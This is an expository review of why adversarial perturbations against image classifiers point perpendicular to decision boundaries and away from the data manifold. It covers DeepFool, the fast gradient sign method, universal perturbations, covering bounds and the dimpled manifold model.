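# The direction of adversarial perturbations: decision boundaries, data manifolds and low-density regions

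## Decision boundaries, data manifolds and the three claims

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognises a picture of a panda but misclassifies a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

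An adversarial perturbation is the difference between an adversarial example and the original input, and the adversarial direction is the direction of that perturbation, regardless of its length. Researchers often say that adversarial directions are perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary and lead away from the data, into regions where data are rare. This description combines three separate claims, one each about the decision boundary, the data manifold and the density of the data.

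*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial perturbations to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, fooled spam filters by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, describes attacks on neural networks and other classifiers of handwritten digits and of PDF files carrying malware. At about the same time, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptible changes could fool deep networks for object recognition, and that result drew wide attention. For GoogLeNet, an image network of the period, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) found perturbations whose average length was about 0.2% of the length of the image, when both are treated as vectors.

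### Scores, boundaries and normals

A classifier takes an image as a list of n numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so the image is a point x in n-dimensional space. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour images, has 32 by 32 pixels and three channels, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The classifier computes a score f_k(x) for each class k and labels the image with the highest-scoring class.

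Take two classes i and j and write

F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x).

F is positive where class i outscores class j and negative where j outscores i. The boundary between them is the set of inputs with F(x) = 0, the definition also used in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026). With more than two classes, only the part of this set where i and j have the two highest scores belongs to the decision boundary, since elsewhere another class scores higher. One equation removes one dimension, so the boundary is a line in a plane, a surface in three-dimensional space, and 3,071-dimensional in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space.

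The gradient ∇F lists the slope of F with respect to each of the n input numbers. At any point on the boundary where ∇F exists and is not zero, it gives the boundary normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that point. To prove this, let x(t) be any path that stays on the boundary. F(x(t)) = 0 at every t, so the rate of change of F along the path is zero. By the chain rule, this rate is ∇F(x(t)) · x′(t), the dot product of the gradient with the direction of travel. Two non-zero vectors with a dot product of zero are perpendicular, so ∇F is perpendicular to every direction of travel along the boundary.

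For a linear classifier, F(x) = w · x + b, the gradient is the weight vector w everywhere and the boundary is flat. For a deep network, the normal can change direction along the boundary, and curvature measures how fast it changes. The gradient at the original input, which lies off the boundary, then differs from the boundary normal. The two directions agree only to the extent that F is close to linear between the input and the boundary.

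### Length and direction

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input numbers. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. Suppose a grey image has 784 pixels and every pixel changes by 0.1. The L-infinity norm of the change is 0.1, and its L2 norm is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Changing just one pixel by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms, so this change is larger than the first in the L-infinity norm but smaller in the L2 norm. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the L-infinity norm need not match what people see, since a change to one corner pixel has the same L-infinity norm as an equal change to every pixel. They use the L2 norm instead.

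Once a norm is chosen, an attack searches for an input x′ that the model mislabels and that satisfies ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the attacker's budget. The minimal perturbation is the shortest change that alters the predicted class, and its length is the margin, the distance from the input to the decision boundary. This perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle under the L2 norm, but usually points in another direction under the L-infinity norm.

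Whether a perturbation changes a classifier's label depends far more on its direction than on its length. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial examples for about 90% of test images (the median over pairs). They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images, up to five times as long as the adversarial one. Only 2.6% of the images changed label under any of them. When the random perturbations were up to ten times as long as the adversarial one, the share rose to about 41%.

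High dimensionality explains much of this. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has a typical component of 1/√3072, or about 0.018, along any one fixed direction, so moving along it barely brings an input closer to a flat boundary. The 0.018 figure is a chance baseline, the value a measurement would take for a randomly chosen direction. An angle or percentage measured for adversarial directions means little without such a baseline.

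### The data manifold

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, most of which look like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as a separate manifold and defines the data manifold as their union.

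If all the data lay on a bent wire in a room, the wire would be a one-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. At any point on the wire, the tangent space is the line that runs in the wire's direction, and the normal space is the plane at right angles to it. The codimension is the dimension of the surrounding space minus that of the manifold, here 3 − 1 = 2. In general, as *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains, a d-dimensional manifold in n-dimensional space has a tangent space of d dimensions and a normal space of n − d. A perturbation that stays on the manifold is on-manifold, and one that leaves it is off-manifold.

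Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this picture to explain why defence is difficult. To withstand every perturbation up to length ε, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the wire. The tube is three-dimensional, but the training data cover only the wire inside it. Adversarial training is an attempt to fill in the tube by generating adversarial examples during training and adding them to the data with their correct labels.

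High codimension also increases the off-manifold share of a perturbation expected by chance. In the room, a random direction has on average two-thirds of its squared length in the normal plane. If the CIFAR-10 images lay on a manifold of 30 dimensions (a number chosen only for illustration), a random direction would have 99% of its squared length in the normal space. A perturbation can therefore be almost entirely off-manifold and still be no more so than a random direction.

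Density is the probability per unit volume that the data distribution, or a model of it, assigns to an input. If the manifold were a wire with no thickness, density would be zero everywhere off it. Real data have some spread, so density falls gradually with distance from the wire. Density also varies along the wire, which can have crowded stretches and almost empty ones.

### Three claims and two drawings

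The boundary claim is that adversarial directions are perpendicular to the decision boundary. The manifold claim is that they are perpendicular to the data manifold, and so lie in its normal space. The density claim is that they lead to inputs of lower density. The first two claims differ because the classifier determines the boundary normal, which is a single line at each point, while the data determine the manifold's normal space, which may have thousands of dimensions.

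Biggio and colleagues gave an early form of the density claim when they warned that an attack by gradient steps may end where p(x) ≈ 0. Szegedy and colleagues gave another when they conjectured that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets". The manifold claim came later, and Sutton and colleagues describe it as a variant of the low-probability idea. The two claims are related, but one can be true when the other is false, and the same holds between each of them and the boundary claim. Two drawings are enough to show most of this.

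In both drawings, the data lie along a horizontal line, with one class on the left and the other on the right. In the first, the boundary is vertical and crosses the line between the classes. The shortest path from any input to the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary and runs along the line of data, so it stays on the manifold. An attacker who moves an input straight up off the line moves it parallel to the boundary, so the input never reaches it.

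In the second drawing, the boundary passes through the same point but makes an angle of only 5 degrees with the line. It still classifies every input correctly. An input 10 units along the line from the crossing point was 10 units from the vertical boundary, but is only 0.87 units from the tilted one. Its shortest perturbation makes an angle of 85 degrees with the line, so it is almost perpendicular to the data. In general, if the boundary crosses the line at an angle θ, an input at distance s along the line from the crossing point has a margin of s · sin θ, and its shortest perturbation makes an angle of 90° − θ with the line.

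Both perturbations meet their boundary at exactly 90 degrees, so the boundary claim is true in both drawings. The manifold claim is false in the first and nearly true in the second. Tanay and Griffin note that the drawings are misleading because a random nudge on paper would often cross the tilted boundary too, but in thousands of dimensions it rarely does.

The boundary's tilt also affects robustness. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) plots two boundaries through one cloud of points in the plane. The boundary perpendicular to the cloud's long axis kept more accuracy under attack than the boundary that was best for unaltered inputs.

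Tanay and Griffin also built an image problem that is close to the first drawing. Every image had random noise in its left half, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the noise. Moving an image along the weight vector turned its right half from black to grey, at the boundary, and then to white. A person would see the class change at the same point, so Tanay and Griffin conclude that this problem has no adversarial examples. But the grey images have zero density, because no image in either class has a grey right half, and they are on the manifold only if one extends it across the gap between the classes.

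That gap is one case where the density claim can hold without the manifold claim. If the data in the first drawing fill the line evenly instead, the perturbation starts and ends at the same density, so the boundary claim holds without the density claim. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) also notes that samples near the decision boundary do not always lie in low-density regions.

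The manifold claim does not imply the boundary claim. Suppose the data lie on a horizontal line and the boundary crosses it at 45 degrees. An attacker who moves straight up moves perpendicular to the manifold but meets the boundary at 45 degrees. This is not the shortest perturbation, but real attacks need not find the shortest, and according to *Persistent Classification* (2024) they tend to cross the boundary obliquely. The density claim can hold when both of the others fail, because an attacker who moves at a slant to both the line and the boundary still ends up where data are rarer.

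Close to the manifold, the manifold claim usually implies the density claim. But a manifold can fold back on itself, so a step perpendicular to a sparse part may land on a dense part. Attackers can also seek out high-density regions. Biggio and colleagues added a term to their attack that pulls it towards regions with many legitimate samples, because a classifier's scores in empty regions are unreliable for the attacker too. With this term, the attack may need a larger change.

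An adversarial perturbation can also leave the data manifold without being perpendicular to it. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example in which the data fill a line segment of length 1 and all belong to one class. The decision boundary is far from the segment except at n dips, each 1/n² wide, where it comes within ε/2. An attacker with budget ε never succeeds by moving only along the segment, and by moving only perpendicular to it succeeds from just a fraction 1/n of the points, which approaches zero as n grows. But once n is large enough, an attacker who can combine the two directions can reach a dip from every point.

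### Three explanations

The literature offers three main explanations for the direction of adversarial perturbations, and they are not all mutually exclusive. The first is geometric. The shortest path to a smooth decision boundary meets it at a right angle, and this path is short when a classifier behaves almost linearly, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) held that deep networks do in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The second, proposed by Tanay and Griffin and later by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, concerns the boundary's position. The boundary can separate the data correctly and still pass close to the data manifold, in regions where no training data constrain it. The third explanation holds that adversarial directions carry real information about the classes, which the network uses and people overlook. It starts from what *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative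 features on deep network boundaries* (2020) calls the discriminative directions of a network.

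## Why the shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary

The geometric explanation requires only a decision boundary that passes close to an input and an attacker who looks for the shortest way across. It requires no assumption about where data lie. On this view, an adversarial direction is normal to the boundary.

### The derivation

Suppose a classifier gives the input x the label i, so that F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) is positive, and suppose class j lies across the nearest stretch of boundary. The minimal perturbation under the L2 norm is the vector r that solves

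minimise ½‖r‖² subject to F(x + r) = 0.

Squaring the length and halving it does not change which r is shortest, and it simplifies the derivative. Lagrange's method replaces this problem with a search for the stationary points of

L(r, λ) = ½‖r‖² + λF(x + r),

where λ is an unknown number called the Lagrange multiplier. At a stationary point the derivative with respect to r is zero, so r + λ∇F(x + r) = 0, or

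r = −λ∇F(x + r).

The gradient at a boundary point is normal to the boundary, so r is perpendicular to the boundary where it lands. One can also picture a ball growing around x until it touches the boundary. At the point of contact, the ball and the boundary have the same tangent plane, and the radius to that point is perpendicular to it.

It is therefore a theorem that L2-minimal perturbations are perpendicular to the boundary. The theorem holds for any classifier whose F has a non-zero gradient where the perturbation lands, including an untrained network with random weights. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) proves it in one line. Finding that a minimal perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary is thus a check on the attack and gives no evidence about how networks work.

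Corners are an exception. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and the boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at edges. If an edge juts out towards the input, the shortest path may end on it. The boundary has no single normal there, and the perturbation points between the normals of the adjoining pieces. Limits on pixel values can also keep the shortest perturbation from being perpendicular. A black pixel cannot get darker, so if moving along the normal would darken it, the shortest permissible perturbation has a different direction.

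A perturbation can be perpendicular to the boundary without being the shortest, so the converse of the theorem is false. For example, an input inside a circular region, away from the centre, has two straight paths that meet the boundary perpendicularly, one at the nearest point and one at the farthest.

### Linear classifiers and DeepFool

For a linear classifier, F(x) = w · x + b and the gradient is w everywhere, so r = −λw. Putting this into F(x + r) = 0 gives F(x) − λ‖w‖² = 0. Hence λ = F(x)/‖w‖², and

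r = −F(x) w/‖w‖².

The length of r is the margin, |F(x)|/‖w‖. If w = (3, 4) and F(x) = 5, then r = −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. With more than two classes, the attacker computes this length for every rival class and picks the smallest.

DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats a network as if it were linear, takes the step that the formula gives, and then checks the label. At the current point x_k it replaces F with its linear approximation, F(x_k) + ∇F(x_k) · r, and moves to the nearest point where that approximation is zero:

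x_{k+1} = x_k − F(x_k) ∇F(x_k)/‖∇F(x_k)‖².

If the label has not changed, DeepFool computes a new gradient and steps again. The final perturbation is the sum of the steps, lengthened by 2% to carry the input over the boundary. One step is enough for a linear classifier. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports that DeepFool typically needs fewer than four steps for modern image networks. So few steps suggest that F is not far from linear over such short distances.

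Each DeepFool step is perpendicular to the boundary of the current linear approximation. If the gradient changes direction between steps, their sum may be neither perpendicular to the real boundary nor the shortest perturbation. The DeepFool paper acknowledges that the method is greedy and may miss the minimum. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later proved that, under smoothness conditions, the steps converge to a point on the boundary. Their proof does not guarantee that the total perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, and in their measurements it often was not.

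After DeepFool crosses the boundary, their own attack computes the gradient at the landing point and keeps only the part of the total perturbation that lies along that gradient. DeepFool then resumes from the shortened perturbation. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the median perturbation length from 0.15 to 0.10, so about a third of DeepFool's typical length was unnecessary.

### Why random noise rarely works

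The typical component of a random direction along the boundary normal is 1/√n, because the n squared components of a unit vector add up to 1 and by symmetry have the same average. A random step of length t therefore brings the input closer to a flat boundary by only about t/√n, or takes it that much further away. To cover a margin of ε, random noise needs a length of about ε√n. (Much of the literature writes this as √d, with d for the input dimension.)

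For a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 0.10, random noise needs a length of about 0.10 × √3072 = 5.5 to reach the boundary. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the minimal perturbation changes a typical value by 0.0018, less than half of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The noise changes a typical value by 0.10, or about 25 levels, and is plainly visible.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general result that covers the range from random noise to a full attack. If the attacker can search only inside a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space, the shortest perturbation that fools a linear classifier is about √(n/m) times as long as the unrestricted one. Setting m = 1 gives random noise, and m = n gives the minimal perturbation. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs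 a perturbation only about ten times the minimum, which may still be too small to see.

They tested the formula on four networks, with 1,000 images for each. Even in subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the average length was within 10% of the prediction for every network. These tests did not measure single random directions, where the predicted gap is widest. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to Gaussian noise and to noise spread evenly over balls in other norms. Its results apply to linear classifiers and to boundaries that are roughly flat near the input.

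The 2016 theorem also allows curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. For a single random direction, the proof requires the radius of curvature to be at least 5n times the margin. With a margin of 0.10 on CIFAR-10, the radius must be over 1,500, while the two most distant possible images are only 55 apart, so such a boundary is practically flat. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the close fit in the experiments is better evidence for the √(n/m) rule in real networks than the theorem is.

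Sutton and colleagues bounded the chance of a lucky hit. If x lies at distance ε from a flat boundary and one samples points evenly from a ball of radius δ around x, the probability that a point falls on the other side is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For δ = 10ε in 3,072 dimensions, this is about 1 in 10 million, so 2,000 samples per image should change the label of no more than about one image in 5,000. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, about 41% of images changed label, far more than a flat boundary would allow. Perhaps the attack often missed the minimal perturbation, so the real margins were smaller than ε, or the boundary curves towards the images in many directions. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

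Noise did much worse on ImageNet, a collection of photographs represented here by 150,528 numbers each. The attack succeeded on 94% of images for ResNet50, a standard image network, but noise up to ten times as long changed the label of only 2.5% of those images. This fits the idea that the gap widens with dimension.

The 1/√n component also helps explain why training on noisy images protects a network so little. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked networks trained on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Adversarial training cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise with the same maximum change per pixel gave an error rate of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so it seldom moves a training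 image far along the normal.

### How the norm changes the direction

The derivation minimised Euclidean length. Suppose the attacker wants instead to keep the largest change to any single pixel as small as possible. For a linear classifier, r must still satisfy w · r = −F(x). The dot product of w and r can be no larger in size than ‖w‖₁ times the largest change, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The largest change is therefore at least |F(x)|/‖w‖₁, and the attacker achieves this minimum by changing every pixel by exactly that amount in the direction that lowers the score:

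r = −F(x) sign(w)/‖w‖₁.

Here sign(w) replaces each positive weight with 1 and each negative weight with −1. In the earlier example, with w = (3, 4) and F(x) = 5, both numbers change by −0.71. The largest change in the L2-minimal perturbation was 0.8.

The cosine of the angle between sign(w) and the normal w is ‖w‖₁/(‖w‖√n). If the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π) and ‖w‖ is close to σ√n. The cosine is then √(2/π), or about 0.80, which gives an angle of about 37 degrees. The angle depends on how similar the weights are in absolute value. It is zero if they are all equal in absolute value, and about 84 degrees if one weight in a hundred is far larger in absolute value than the other 99.

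So the best L-infinity attack on a perfectly flat boundary is generally not perpendicular to it, but it is much closer to perpendicular than a random direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a cosine of 0.80 with the boundary's normal is about 44 times the 0.018 typical of a random direction.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy based their explanation of adversarial examples on this L-infinity case. If a linear model has n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction changes the score by εmn. The change in score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only ε. They argued that deep networks share this weakness because designers deliberately make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train.

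Their fast gradient sign method applies the idea to a network in one step. It adds ε · sign(∇J) to the image, where J is the training loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the correct label. The method is exact for a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 it raised that classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With ε = 0.1, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 images.

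Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the fast gradient sign method with DeepFool by the Euclidean length of their perturbations. On MNIST, the fast gradient sign perturbations for LeNet, a small convolutional network, were on average as long as the images, while DeepFool's were a fifth of that length. The comparison favours DeepFool, since the fast gradient sign method does not try to minimise Euclidean length. But for a linear classifier with Gaussian weights, using the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient itself would lengthen the perturbation by only 25%, so most of the gap must have other causes. Two likely ones are that the method computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and that this comparison used a single ε for the whole test set. That ε was large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, so images close to the boundary went far past it.

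Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that splits a straight line through input space exactly into the segments on which a ReLU network is linear. They found more non-linearity along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions, and concluded that a core assumption of the linear explanation is false. This is evidence against any claim that networks are especially linear along the directions attacks take. It is weaker evidence against the geometric view, because a function's slope can change many times without changing much, and the derivation of the right angle does not assume linearity.

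### Flat boundaries and shared normals

Whether the boundary is flat near real images is a separate question from whether the score is linear between an image and the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured the boundary's curvature for two networks, LeNet and Network in Network, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the curvature there in every direction along the boundary. The curvature was close to zero in the great majority of directions but substantial in a few.

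These few directions were much the same for different images. The researchers collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and extracted the 200 that best represented the set. The boundary was also unusually curved along the leading shared directions near images that were not used to compute them. Adversarial perturbations had a much larger component in the 200-dimensional subspace spanned by these directions than random noise did. On average, this component was 0.64 times as long as the whole perturbation for LeNet and 0.60 times for Network in Network. For random noise the figure was 0.25, as expected from √(200/3072). The subspace makes up 6.5% of the dimensions but contained about 41% of the squared length of LeNet's perturbations.

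LeNet was also much more sensitive to noise inside the subspace than to noise outside it. A flat boundary has one normal and no curved directions, so treating the boundary as a nearby plane is incomplete. The actual boundary is flat in most directions but curves in a few, and the network is most vulnerable in those few.

Two-dimensional plots of the boundary can hide this. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows slices through the boundary of one network near one image. The boundary is sharply curved in some slices, flat in another, and far from the image in a slice along two random directions. Fawzi and colleagues also published two-dimensional slices in 2016 to support low curvature. Each went through the minimal perturbation and one random direction, so these slices could easily have missed the rare curved directions.

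If the boundary faces in similar directions near different images, one perturbation might change the labels of many of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for such a perturbation for networks trained on ImageNet. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images one at a time. For each image x, if x + v keeps its original label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes x + v across the boundary, and adds this change to v. If v then exceeds the permitted length, the algorithm shrinks it to that length. It goes through the set repeatedly until v changes enough labels.

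When the length of v was capped at 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image, a single vector changed 82% to 90% of the labels on new images, depending on the network. The researchers estimated that random noise would have to be about ten times longer, around 20,000, to change the labels of most images. A universal perturbation is far longer than the minimal perturbation of a typical image, which is about 50 by the √n rule.

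To examine the normals themselves, they computed the minimal perturbation for many images on CaffeNet, another image network, scaled each one to length 1 and put them all in a matrix. The singular values show how many independent directions the vectors effectively occupy. They fall slowly for random unit vectors, which point in all directions, but they fell quickly for the boundary normals, so most of the normals lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

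The researchers drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 leading directions and added it to images they had not used to find the subspace. It changed the labels of nearly 38% of them. A random vector of the same length from the whole input space changed the labels of 10%, and the optimised universal perturbation changed the labels of 85%. The 38% is high because even a random vector from the right subspace points away from the nearest boundary for about half of all images.

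Shared curvature and shared normals may reflect the same property of the boundary. Moving along a surface in one of its main directions of curvature tilts the normal in that same direction, so a boundary that curves in only a few directions has normals that vary in only a few directions. But the two experiments used different networks and data, and neither tested this link.

### Typical inputs and the small margin

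Sutton and colleagues studied how common vulnerable inputs are, using a model with two classes of data, each spread inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The centres of the balls are 2ε apart, and the classifier is a flat boundary halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily when ε is small, but in high dimensions nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to any given plane through its centre. Almost every data point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary and about ε away from it, as its centre is.

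When n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and the data are spread evenly through each ball, the proven bounds imply that the classifier errs on at most about 1 input in 10 million, and that at most about 1 in 10 million is safe from a perturbation of length 0.2. If random noise of up to the same length is added to a random input, the chance of an error is at most about 1 in 45,000. The classifier can therefore be accurate, resistant to random noise and vulnerable on almost every input, without any pockets or folds in its boundary. A further theorem shows that a perturbation which carries one input well past the boundary will also work on another input of the same class, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. This gives a simple explanation for universal perturbations. Versions of these bounds hold for more general data and for boundaries that are warped rather than flat.

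In a variant of the model, the classes fill two half-balls with their flat faces towards each other. If the faces touch, random noise changes labels at a rate that does not shrink to zero as the dimension grows. With a gap of any fixed size between the faces, the rate does shrink to zero, so in high dimensions even a small gap keeps random testing from revealing the vulnerability.

Sutton and colleagues set that small margin themselves when they chose the distance between the balls. The rest of the geometric explanation also assumes the margin. The formula |F(x)|/‖w‖ gives the distance to a boundary that training has already fixed, and the √n rule compares the lengths of two routes to it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy come closest to explaining the small margin when they point out that many tiny changes add up, but the sum has to exceed |F(x)|, and their argument does not show how large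 |F(x)| will be. A vertical boundary and a tilted one can classify the same line of data equally well, with margins that differ more than tenfold. Which one a network learns depends on the data and the training, which the geometric explanation leaves out.

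## Why boundaries may lie close beside the data manifold

According to the second explanation, the decision boundary can run close beside the data manifold, where no training example constrains it, without causing errors on real images. This accounts for the small margin that the geometric explanation assumes. It also supports the manifold claim, since the nearest part of such a boundary lies to the side of the data. Researchers have worked on the idea since 2013 and still disagree about why the boundary is so close.

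### Low-probability pockets

When Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples for deep networks, they suggested that these inputs form a set that has extremely low probability but is dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Test data would almost never fall into the set, but every test input would have members of it nearby.

Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into an example. Suppose the correct label of a number is its sign, and a classifier labels irrational numbers correctly and rational numbers wrongly. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier will, with probability 1, make no errors on a random test set. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number, and the classifier mislabels all of them.

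They object that nobody had explained why training would produce anything so strange. Szegedy and colleagues pointed to the strong non-linearity of deep networks, but linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, even though their flat boundaries have no pockets. The analogy with the rational numbers also cannot be literally true of a network with continuous scores. If such a network gives the wrong class the strictly highest score at one input, it does so throughout some small ball around that input, whereas the rational numbers contain no interval. A weaker version, with many tiny but solid pockets, remains possible, although later experiments on the regions around adversarial examples provide evidence against it.

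### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin also rejected the linear explanation, in which many tiny changes add up to a large change in score when the input has many dimensions. They pointed out that the score is itself a sum over all the input dimensions. If the weights and pixel values have the same distribution in larger images, the score and the change in it grow together, and their ratio stays the same.

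They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the flat boundary with the widest margin. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The large images have 51 times as many pixels, so the typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases.

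This result depends on enlargement making the new pixels near-copies of their neighbours, so that they push the score in the same direction. If the new pixels were independent and the weights averaged zero, the score would grow only with the square root of the number of pixels, and the linear argument would hold. The experiment therefore shows that high dimension alone is not enough to make a classifier more vulnerable.

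Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary is tilted, as in the second drawing described earlier, so that it separates the classes correctly but runs almost parallel to the data. To measure the tilt, they compare a flat boundary with that of the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer. That classifier's weight vector points along the line between the two class means. The deviation angle δ is the angle between this vector and the weight vector of the flat boundary. If the flat boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, its distance from each mean is proportional to cos δ and shrinks to zero as δ approaches 90 degrees.

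A decision boundary can tilt a long way with almost no loss of accuracy if its normal turns towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.001 along another. By Tanay and Griffin's formula for normally distributed data, turning the normal from 9 to 81 degrees away from the first axis changes the predicted labels of only 0.2% of inputs. The same turn reduces the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth of its original value.

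Tanay and Griffin attribute the boundary's tilt to overfitting. They trained support vector machines on the 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting every detail of its training data. With the strongest penalty, the deviation angle was 4 degrees and the weight vector looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. With the weakest, the angle was 83 degrees, which brings the class means about eight times closer to a boundary midway between them, and the weight vector looked like random noise. An intermediate penalty gave the lowest error on new digits, so some tilt may be needed for accuracy, although the most extreme tilt came with lower accuracy.

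These experiments used only linear classifiers, and overfitting in this sense does not carry over easily to deep networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a standard network that labels 94.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none when an attack changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. A network can evidently generalise well to new images and still have a boundary very close to nearly all of them.

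### Codimension and the covering bound

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell offer an explanation that does not rely on overfitting. A robust classifier must be correct throughout a tube around the data manifold, and they compare the volume of this tube with the volume that training examples can cover.

Suppose the data manifold is a flat square sheet of side L in an n-dimensional input space, so its codimension is n − 2. The training points form a square grid on the sheet with spacing s, and balls of radius r around them just cover the sheet. The centre of each grid square is farthest from the training points, at a distance of s/√2 from the corners. This distance must equal r, so s = √2 r and the grid has about L²/(2r²) points.

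Write V_n for the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. Even if no two balls overlap, their total volume is at most

(L²/2r²) · V_n rⁿ.

The tube of radius r contains an (n − 2)-dimensional ball of radius r at right angles to every point of the sheet, so its volume is at least

L² · V_{n−2} r^{n−2}.

When one divides the first volume by the second, L and r cancel. Since V_n = (2π/n) V_{n−2}, the share of the tube that the balls cover is at most

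V_n / (2V_{n−2}) = π/n.

The covered share is 31% for n = 10, 3.1% for n = 100, 0.31% for n = 1,000 and 0.1% for the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. In that last case, a learner could correctly label every point on the sheet and every point within r of a training point, yet assign arbitrary labels in 99.9% of the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar bound for curved manifolds of any dimension. For a fixed number of training points, the covered share goes to zero as the codimension grows.

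However, the uncovered region is closer to the training data than its volume suggests. Any point in the tube is at most r from the sheet, and the point directly below it on the sheet is at most r from a training point. By Pythagoras' theorem, the original point is therefore at most √2 r from that training point. Balls with a radius about 41% larger would cover the whole tube, although each would have 2^{n/2} times the volume.

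High codimension does not make every classifier vulnerable either. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training point, and the region belonging to each training point extends far out at right angles to the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this classifier with a learner guaranteed to be correct only in balls around the training points, which is their idealised version of adversarial training. When the two classes lie on parallel flat sheets of dimension d, the learner with the ball guarantee needs at least 2^{d/2} times as many training points for the same robustness, or about a thousand times as many for d = 20.

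Codimension allows a classifier to make errors, but it doesn't explain why networks make them. That explanation depends on what a network learns off the manifold.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They trained a small network on clusters of red and blue points lying on a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube. The decision boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than separating them with vertical walls as one might expect.

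Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the first, the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the boundary moves close to the data manifold. Suppose the manifold is a sheet and the boundary starts well above it, so that every point on the sheet is labelled blue. The red points are then misclassified, and each update pushes the boundary down towards them. If the boundary starts below the sheet, errors on blue points push it up. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, shallow bulges form in the boundary and put each cluster on its correct side.

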